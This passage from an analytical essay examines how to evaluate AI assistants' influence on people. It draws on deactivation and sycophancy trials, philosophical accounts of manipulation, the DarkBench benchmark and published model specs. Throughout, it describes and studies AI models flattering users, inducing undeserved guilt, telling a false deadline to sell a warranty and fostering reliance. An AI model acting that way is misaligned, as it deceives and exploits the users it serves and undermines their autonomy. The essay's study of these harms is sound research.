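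The problem extends beyond toy examples. Developers often train assistants on ratings that people give after reading a reply, which Carroll and colleagues liken to the final standard. An assistant can earn a high rating by being useful or by winning the reader over. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the related argument that we can't tell from an AI satisfying the preferences people express whether it is respecting them or shaping what they come to want.

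### Reasons to doubt the later self, and the earlier one

Philosophers have reasons to distrust both versions of Nina. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available. Someone with nobody to confide in might likewise come to prefer an assistant, and that preference would be weak evidence that the assistant is better for them than a friend. But it can be sensible to stop wanting what one can't have.

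L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) gives a reason to doubt the earlier self's preferences as a baseline. Paul's examples include having a child and becoming a vampire. People can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like for them, and it may change what they care about, so their existing preferences can't settle whether to go ahead. Planning a week with an assistant is rarely so dramatic, but Nina in January may not have known what it was like to be absorbed in her work.

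It would help to know how the preference changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral judgments over time from ones that an AI should ignore. If people are working out what they think as they make decisions, their later answers may deserve more weight. But learning and flattery can produce the same change in someone's answers, so comparing the answers alone doesn't show which caused it.

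### When few people are unassisted

A simpler baseline might be people who have never used an assistant, but they are getting harder to find. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which about a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI daily. Those who still avoid it probably differ from users in age, occupation or attitude to technology.

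Taking the assistant away from a random group of users avoids this problem but creates another, because they may have come to rely on it. In the laptop warranty example, 30 of 100 unaided shoppers would buy the warranty, and 20 buy it after talking to the assistant. Suppose the 30 is for shoppers who never had an assistant, and that 36 of 100 shoppers who have just lost theirs buy the warranty because they are out of practice at comparing prices. The assistant reduces sales by 10 compared with the first group, which measures how much it has changed shopping since people adopted it. It reduces sales by 16 compared with the second group, which is the expected rise in sales if it went offline tomorrow.

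People assigned to a group without AI may use it anyway. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that 13% of the control group in its online experiment did so. The researchers had direct evidence for 6% and inferred the other 7% from sudden jumps in the length of their text. Such use makes the measured effect smaller than it would be against a group with no access to AI.

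*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that even people who comply may lose motivation because they feel deprived, which exaggerates AI's benefits, or work harder to prove they can manage without AI, which hides those benefits.

### Taking AI away for two weeks

Researchers could still keep a random group off AI for a long time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants, some for 14 days and the rest for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. The one-day group was the control. Because both groups gave up AI, participants' expectations are less likely to explain the result.

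The 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the experiment ended, when people could use AI again. The experiment had no significant effect on mood or broader measures of well-being.

The sample excluded people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week. More of the 14-day group than the control group finished the study (86% against 74%), perhaps because they stood to earn $80 for abstaining and the control group only $5.71. Of those in the 14-day group who finished, 81% fully complied.

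The experiment measures what happens when established users stop, not what they would be like if they had never started. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had had ChatGPT accounts longer, so the difference between these two baselines may grow with time. Two weeks might also be too short for someone like Nina to recover her old preferences.

A hold-out lasting years would allow more time to detect such changes, but more people would drop out or cheat, and the assistant itself would change. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 study in which people disclosed less about themselves to a chatbot over three weeks. Akbulut and colleagues found that people disclosed more over five days with a 2026 model. The different tasks in the two studies may also have affected the results, but a long hold-out could easily end up measuring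 the effect of a product people no longer use.

### Comparing assistants with one another

It is much easier to give everybody an assistant and vary which one they get. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with an assistant on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and the control had neither. People in all three groups came to feel closer to the assistant at about the same rate. Comparing the groups therefore shows almost no effect of personalisation on closeness, but it can't show what five days with any assistant did.

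Comparing people with a control group can also hide which version of the assistant is changing them. Over five days, the control group became less comfortable asking experts for advice, while the survey-based group stayed about the same. The survey-based group was more comfortable than the control group at the end, which by itself would suggest that the survey-based assistant had encouraged people to consult experts.

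Other trials have similar controls. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compares, over 20 daily sessions, assistants that seek a relationship with the user with assistants that avoid one. This works well for helping a company choose between the designs, but it can't detect effects the designs share.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 1,364 people. One group had no assigned AI, and the others discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant 12 times in three weeks. Those with the sycophantic assistant ended up less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became more inclined to ask the assistant for advice, relative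 to friends and family.

Most of the reported comparisons are with the neutral assistant, which isolates the effect of flattery better than the critical assistants used as controls in the short experiments on sycophancy. The group with no AI only completed the first and last surveys. If its members had differed from the rest, either the assistant or the 12 sessions spent thinking about dilemmas could have caused the difference.

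### Using answers from before

People's earlier answers are the most direct record of what they used to want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day trial, conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned the topics of conversation and asked participants before and after the trial whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues.

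| Topic of the daily chats | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 |
| Not personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 |

The share who would choose a human also fell, from 82.1% to 76.5% overall (people could choose both). Without the earlier answers, a final survey would have missed the change, and the randomly assigned topics link it to the conversations. Personal chats raised the preference for AI by 12.8 points compared with non-personal ones. The two groups started from rather different levels, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for people's first answers.

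Every group used ChatGPT, as an earlier report on the trial also shows (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, 2025), so the non-personal group can't show what would have happened in a month without it. That group's answers hardly changed, which suggests little general drift, unless drift and the effect of the non-personal chats cancelled each other out.

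It is also unclear whether the change was for the worse. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. Of those who talked to the AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who talked to a human. The AI gave people more emotional support than they had expected, so some of them may simply have corrected a low opinion of it, which is how people usually learn what they like.

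Participants gave these answers before the study, but they may already have used AI by then. About a quarter already wanted to discuss personal issues with an AI on the first day. To get earlier answers, companies could ask new users a few questions when they sign up, and school surveys could reach children before they start using AI. Researchers would still need a randomised comparison to allow for drift in preferences.

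### Asking under several conditions

Researchers could also question the same person more than once, for example by asking Nina what matters to her while she is using the assistant, after a month without it, and after a month with an assistant that is equally warm about her friends. If she prefers the shop every time, the preference at least doesn't depend on continued praise. If her answers differ, she is in Bob's position, and somebody has to decide which answer counts.

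A break can change people's reported behavior without much changing their actual behavior. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the 14-day group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group, but the usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference.

A break also can't restore the choice Nina had in January. If her friends have stopped calling by July, a month without the assistant leaves her to choose between the shop and an empty evening. She may prefer the shop because, like the fox with the grapes, she no longer wants what she can't have. A fairer test would give her some time with her friends before asking what she prefers.

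## Can influence be judged without a baseline?

If we judge the assistant's method, we might not have to choose between Nina in January and Nina in July as the baseline. The assistant praised her whenever she worked late, whether or not the work was worth doing, and we can object to that without knowing what she would have wanted otherwise. Many philosophers think manipulation is wrong because of how it works, regardless of what it changes, but they disagree about which feature of the method makes it wrong.

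### Hidden, faulty or indifferent

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. The vulnerability can be one that nearly everybody has, such as a tendency to leave default settings alone, or one specific to a particular person at a bad moment. Their law review article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), begins with cases including advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers.

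Persuasion gives people reasons and coercion leaves them no acceptable alternative, but in both cases they know how they are being influenced. Manipulation is hidden from them. It can cost them money, but Susser and colleagues consider the threat to their autonomy the deeper harm. So a shopper may still have a complaint if an assistant covertly steered them towards a laptop, even a good one.

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, introduces manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something they were "not initially inclined to do". This uses the person's initial inclination as a baseline, so it would leave out the shopper who already wanted the warranty before the assistant agreed with her. But Noggle's best-known account doesn't need that baseline. On that account, manipulating someone means trying to put them into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a desire for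 something they have no reason to want, or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains that influence must be intentional to count as manipulation, and that the standard for what is faulty is the manipulator's own. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago's influence on Othello counts as manipulation because Iago knows there is nothing to be jealous about. If he had sincerely believed that Othello's wife was unfaithful, he would have been wrong, but saying so would not have been manipulation.

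In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk calls influence manipulative if the influencer chooses a method because it will work, and not out of an aim to show the other person reasons. This "indifference view" requires neither secrecy nor an intention to mislead. Klenk compares such influence to sharing fake news, which people often do to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but the truth has little to do with what they share. Klenk used to call this indifference "carelessness", but dropped the word because it suggested laziness, and many manipulators plan very carefully.

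### Accidental flattery and open guilt

Suppose the assistant that praised the woman's business plan had learned to flatter from users' ratings, although nobody at the company wanted it to. She doesn't know that it tells nearly everyone the same thing, so the influence is hidden, and it relies on a very common weakness for praise. But Susser and colleagues define manipulation as a *use* of technology to influence someone, and it is unclear who is using the flattery. She now has the sort of false belief that a manipulator would have aimed for, but on Noggle's account nobody manipulated her, because nobody intended to mislead her.

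Klenk's account does cover this case, because the ratings, rather than the plan's merits, explain the praise. Two essays from the same blog series support this reading. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* looks for manipulation within influence that is not accidental but need not be intended. *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* warns that generative AI makes unwitting manipulation more likely. For example, a charity worker with no bad intentions might ask an AI for an effective fundraising letter and send out a manipulative one.

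But ratings help explain everything the assistant says, including its accurate answers, so its good advice would seem manipulative too. A better test is whether the praise depends on the plan. Researchers could show the assistant the same plan with and without the rent. If it calls both versions outstanding, the merits of the plan don't explain the praise. This test also makes a comparison, but between two of the assistant's answers, so nobody has to estimate what the woman would have done.

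Suppose a subscriber tries to cancel a fitness app. On the company's instructions, the app's assistant says it is going to make her feel guilty, because guilt works, then lists the hours it has spent on her training plan and asks how she can walk away.

Nothing here is hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have to call the tactic something other than manipulation. They could answer that she sees the tactic without seeing how strongly it affects her, but that stretches "covertly" a long way. On Noggle's account, whether it is manipulation depends on whether the guilt is appropriate. She owes a computer program nothing for its time, and the company presumably knows that. If the assistant had reminded her that she promised her daughter she would get fit, some guilt might be appropriate, and the reminder would be fair.

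On Klenk's account, the true reminder could also be objectionable if the company chose it only because it kept the most subscribers. That seems harsh for a true reminder, but the company would have used a false one if that had kept more subscribers.

| Account | Accidental flattery | Open, undeserved guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | Unclear, since nobody is using it | Not manipulation, since nothing is hidden |
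| Noggle | Not manipulation, since nobody intends it | Manipulation |
| Klenk | Manipulation | Manipulation |

Everyday language doesn't settle these disagreements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that calling something manipulation usually expresses moral disapproval, and asks whether manipulation is always immoral. Anyone building a test for manipulation has to decide which of these cases it should catch.

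### Turning methods into scores

Measuring manipulation by its methods requires a list of them, which El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues compiled in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They distinguish rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning and trustworthy evidence, from manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information. They also argue that most safeguards had focused on harm from the outcome of persuasion and neglected harm from the process.

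Their list has six broad mechanisms. The examples here apply them to the laptop warranty.

| Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | The assistant is friendly and agreeable before it mentions the warranty |
| Anthropomorphism | It talks about a laptop it once lost |
| Personalisation | It picks the risk that worries this shopper most |
| Deception and lack of transparency | It hides the shop's commission |
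| Manipulative strategies | It makes her feel guilty or afraid |
| Alteration of the choice environment | It presents the warranty as the standard option |

Some of these mechanisms are often harmless, while others, such as hiding a commission, are much harder to defend. Good doctors build trust and tailor advice to the patient, so counting every instance would wrongly class them as manipulative.

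DarkBench, which Kran, Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025, is a benchmark based on a different list. It has 660 prompts, 110 for each of six categories. Other AI models judge whether each reply contains the pattern for its category, and the score is the share that do.

| Category | What counts |
|---|---|
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship to keep the user coming back |
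| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's beliefs uncritically |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the model is human or has human experiences |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation |
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked only to reword or summarise it |

The average across the 14 models was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% to 61%. Sneaking was the most common pattern, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%. The researchers wrote the prompts to bring these patterns out, so the figures don't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. One category isn't really about influencing the user, since a person who asks for misinformation and gets it has received what they wanted.

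Some of the categories also involve comparisons. A model that ranks its developer's chatbot first is biased only if a fair ranking would have put it lower. Sneaking is easier to judge because the grader can compare a summary with the original text. Neither judgment requires predicting what the user would have chosen.

The models tested in DarkBench date from 2024 or earlier. In DeepMind's tests, the newer Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques in only 1.9% of its replies when it had no persuasive goal. The two tests count different things, and only DarkBench uses prompts designed to elicit the behavior it counts, so the gap between 1.9% and DarkBench's 48% doesn't show that models have improved.

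Rates as low as 1.9% are also sensitive to mistakes by the grader. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are manipulative, and a grader catches 18 of them but also flags 5% of the other 980. It flags 67 replies in total, so the measured rate is 6.7% instead of 2%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged replies are not manipulative. Researchers can correct for this by running the grader on replies they know are not manipulative, much as the expert in the Listerine case allowed for people who already believed the message.

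### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on how their models may influence people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises its rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. By default, the model should approach questions objectively. It can take a side if a user or developer explicitly asks, but not because it guesses the user would like it to.

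The preceding year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), set a clear process test by telling the assistant never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, whether or not the steering changed anyone's mind. Its examples of steering included psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints. OpenAI's "red-line principles" also ruled out using its models for manipulation, and the October revision left those principles unchanged, according to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

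The words "of its own" left a gap, because a developer could instruct the model to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI acknowledged that the user might not know about the instruction. It generally allowed this, though its usage policies prohibit some forms of intentional deception. Susser and colleagues would presumably worry more about whether an agenda is hidden than about who set it. OpenAI was stricter about ChatGPT itself, saying that third-party customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

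The October revision also refers to what users would endorse. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think. The model can point out, for example, that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

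OpenAI therefore uses both tests, but differently. The process test forbids certain methods, while a prediction of what the user would choose if informed gives the model a reason to speak up but doesn't authorize it to act. This fits OpenAI's position in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that, because the company values human autonomy, models should follow a chain of command instead of deciding for themselves what benefits humanity. Because the model can only speak up, a wrong prediction also does little damage, since the user can correct it.

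Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is a fair example. The right thing for an assistant to say to Nina in July is much less clear, when she may have thought carefully and still prefer the shop.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, defines manipulation mainly by method, as influencing people through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, a condition close to Noggle's. The constitution adds a test of openness, under which something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. The fitness app's assistant would pass the openness test because it announced its tactic, but it would fail the condition on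 emotional appeals.

Anthropic uses a baseline to judge reliance on Claude. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can simply write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. Using a baseline for reliance is probably right, because method alone can't show whether asking an assistant for help every day is good for someone. The same helpful answer may suit one person and hold another back.

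Models don't always follow the rules their developers publish. *SpecEval* (2025) recounts that an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic, although the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI still says its models do not fully reflect the Spec.

### Why judge the method?

One reason to judge influence without a baseline is that a failed attempt can still wrong someone. Suppose an assistant lies to a shopper that a warranty offer ends in ten minutes, but she buys nothing because she left her card at home. She would have bought nothing without the lie too, so comparing the two choices reveals no distortion. But the assistant still tried to trick her, and it will tell the next shopper the same thing. European law similarly blacklists some practices as unfair whatever their effect.

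A developer can also check a model's replies before anyone uses it and repeat the check after every update. Measuring effects takes hundreds or thousands of participants and exposes some of them to the manipulation the developer wants to prevent.

Judging the method also helps when preferences change, because we can object to the praise Nina got without knowing which version of her was right about her friends. We would still need to know that to decide whether she ended up worse off.

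### Does the baseline come back?

One objection is that words like "faulty", "undue" and "bypassing reason" already assume a standard of good reasoning. When an assistant makes a shopper anxious about repairs, her anxiety is faulty only if it is greater than it should be. To say how anxious she should be, we seem to need to know how a well-informed person would react, which is the informed baseline again.

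But a standard for reasoning doesn't require a prediction of what someone would have chosen. A maths teacher can mark a proof wrong without knowing what the pupil would have written on another day. If an assistant tells a shopper that one laptop in five fails within a year, when the true figure is one in fifty, the claim is false whatever the shopper does next. Two shoppers who know the true figure may reasonably make different choices because one dislikes risk more than the other. The process standard requires the assistant to give the true figure, but it doesn't have to determine which of them should buy the warranty.

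That reply works well for false claims and false deadlines, but less well for emotions and emphasis, because people don't agree on how proud a person should be of a business plan or how guilty she should feel about a broken promise. Noggle avoids the need for agreement by using the manipulator's own standards, but this excuses a cult recruiter who sincerely believes that everyone should be terrified of the outside world. It is also unclear what an AI model's own standards would be, particularly if it was trained to call every plan outstanding. An outside standard would avoid both problems, but somebody would have to choose it, just as somebody has to choose which facts an informed choice requires.

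A more practical weakness of lists of techniques is that they contain only what their compilers thought of. In the experiments with elite debaters, much of the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much material it produced. Neither El-Sayed and colleagues' mechanisms nor DarkBench's categories include long, fast answers full of facts. Adding them would be awkward, because users often ask for such answers. A model trained to avoid everything on a list may also learn to influence people in ways that the list leaves out.

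Finally, a count of techniques can be a poor guide to harm, as the DeepMind study suggests. Suppose one assistant uses guilt in 30 of every 100 conversations and sells no extra warranties, while another uses it in two and sells ten extra warranties by giving true but one-sided facts. The first assistant scores far worse. That may seem right to someone who cares about how people are treated, but a regulator who used the score to find where shoppers were losing the most money would investigate the wrong company.
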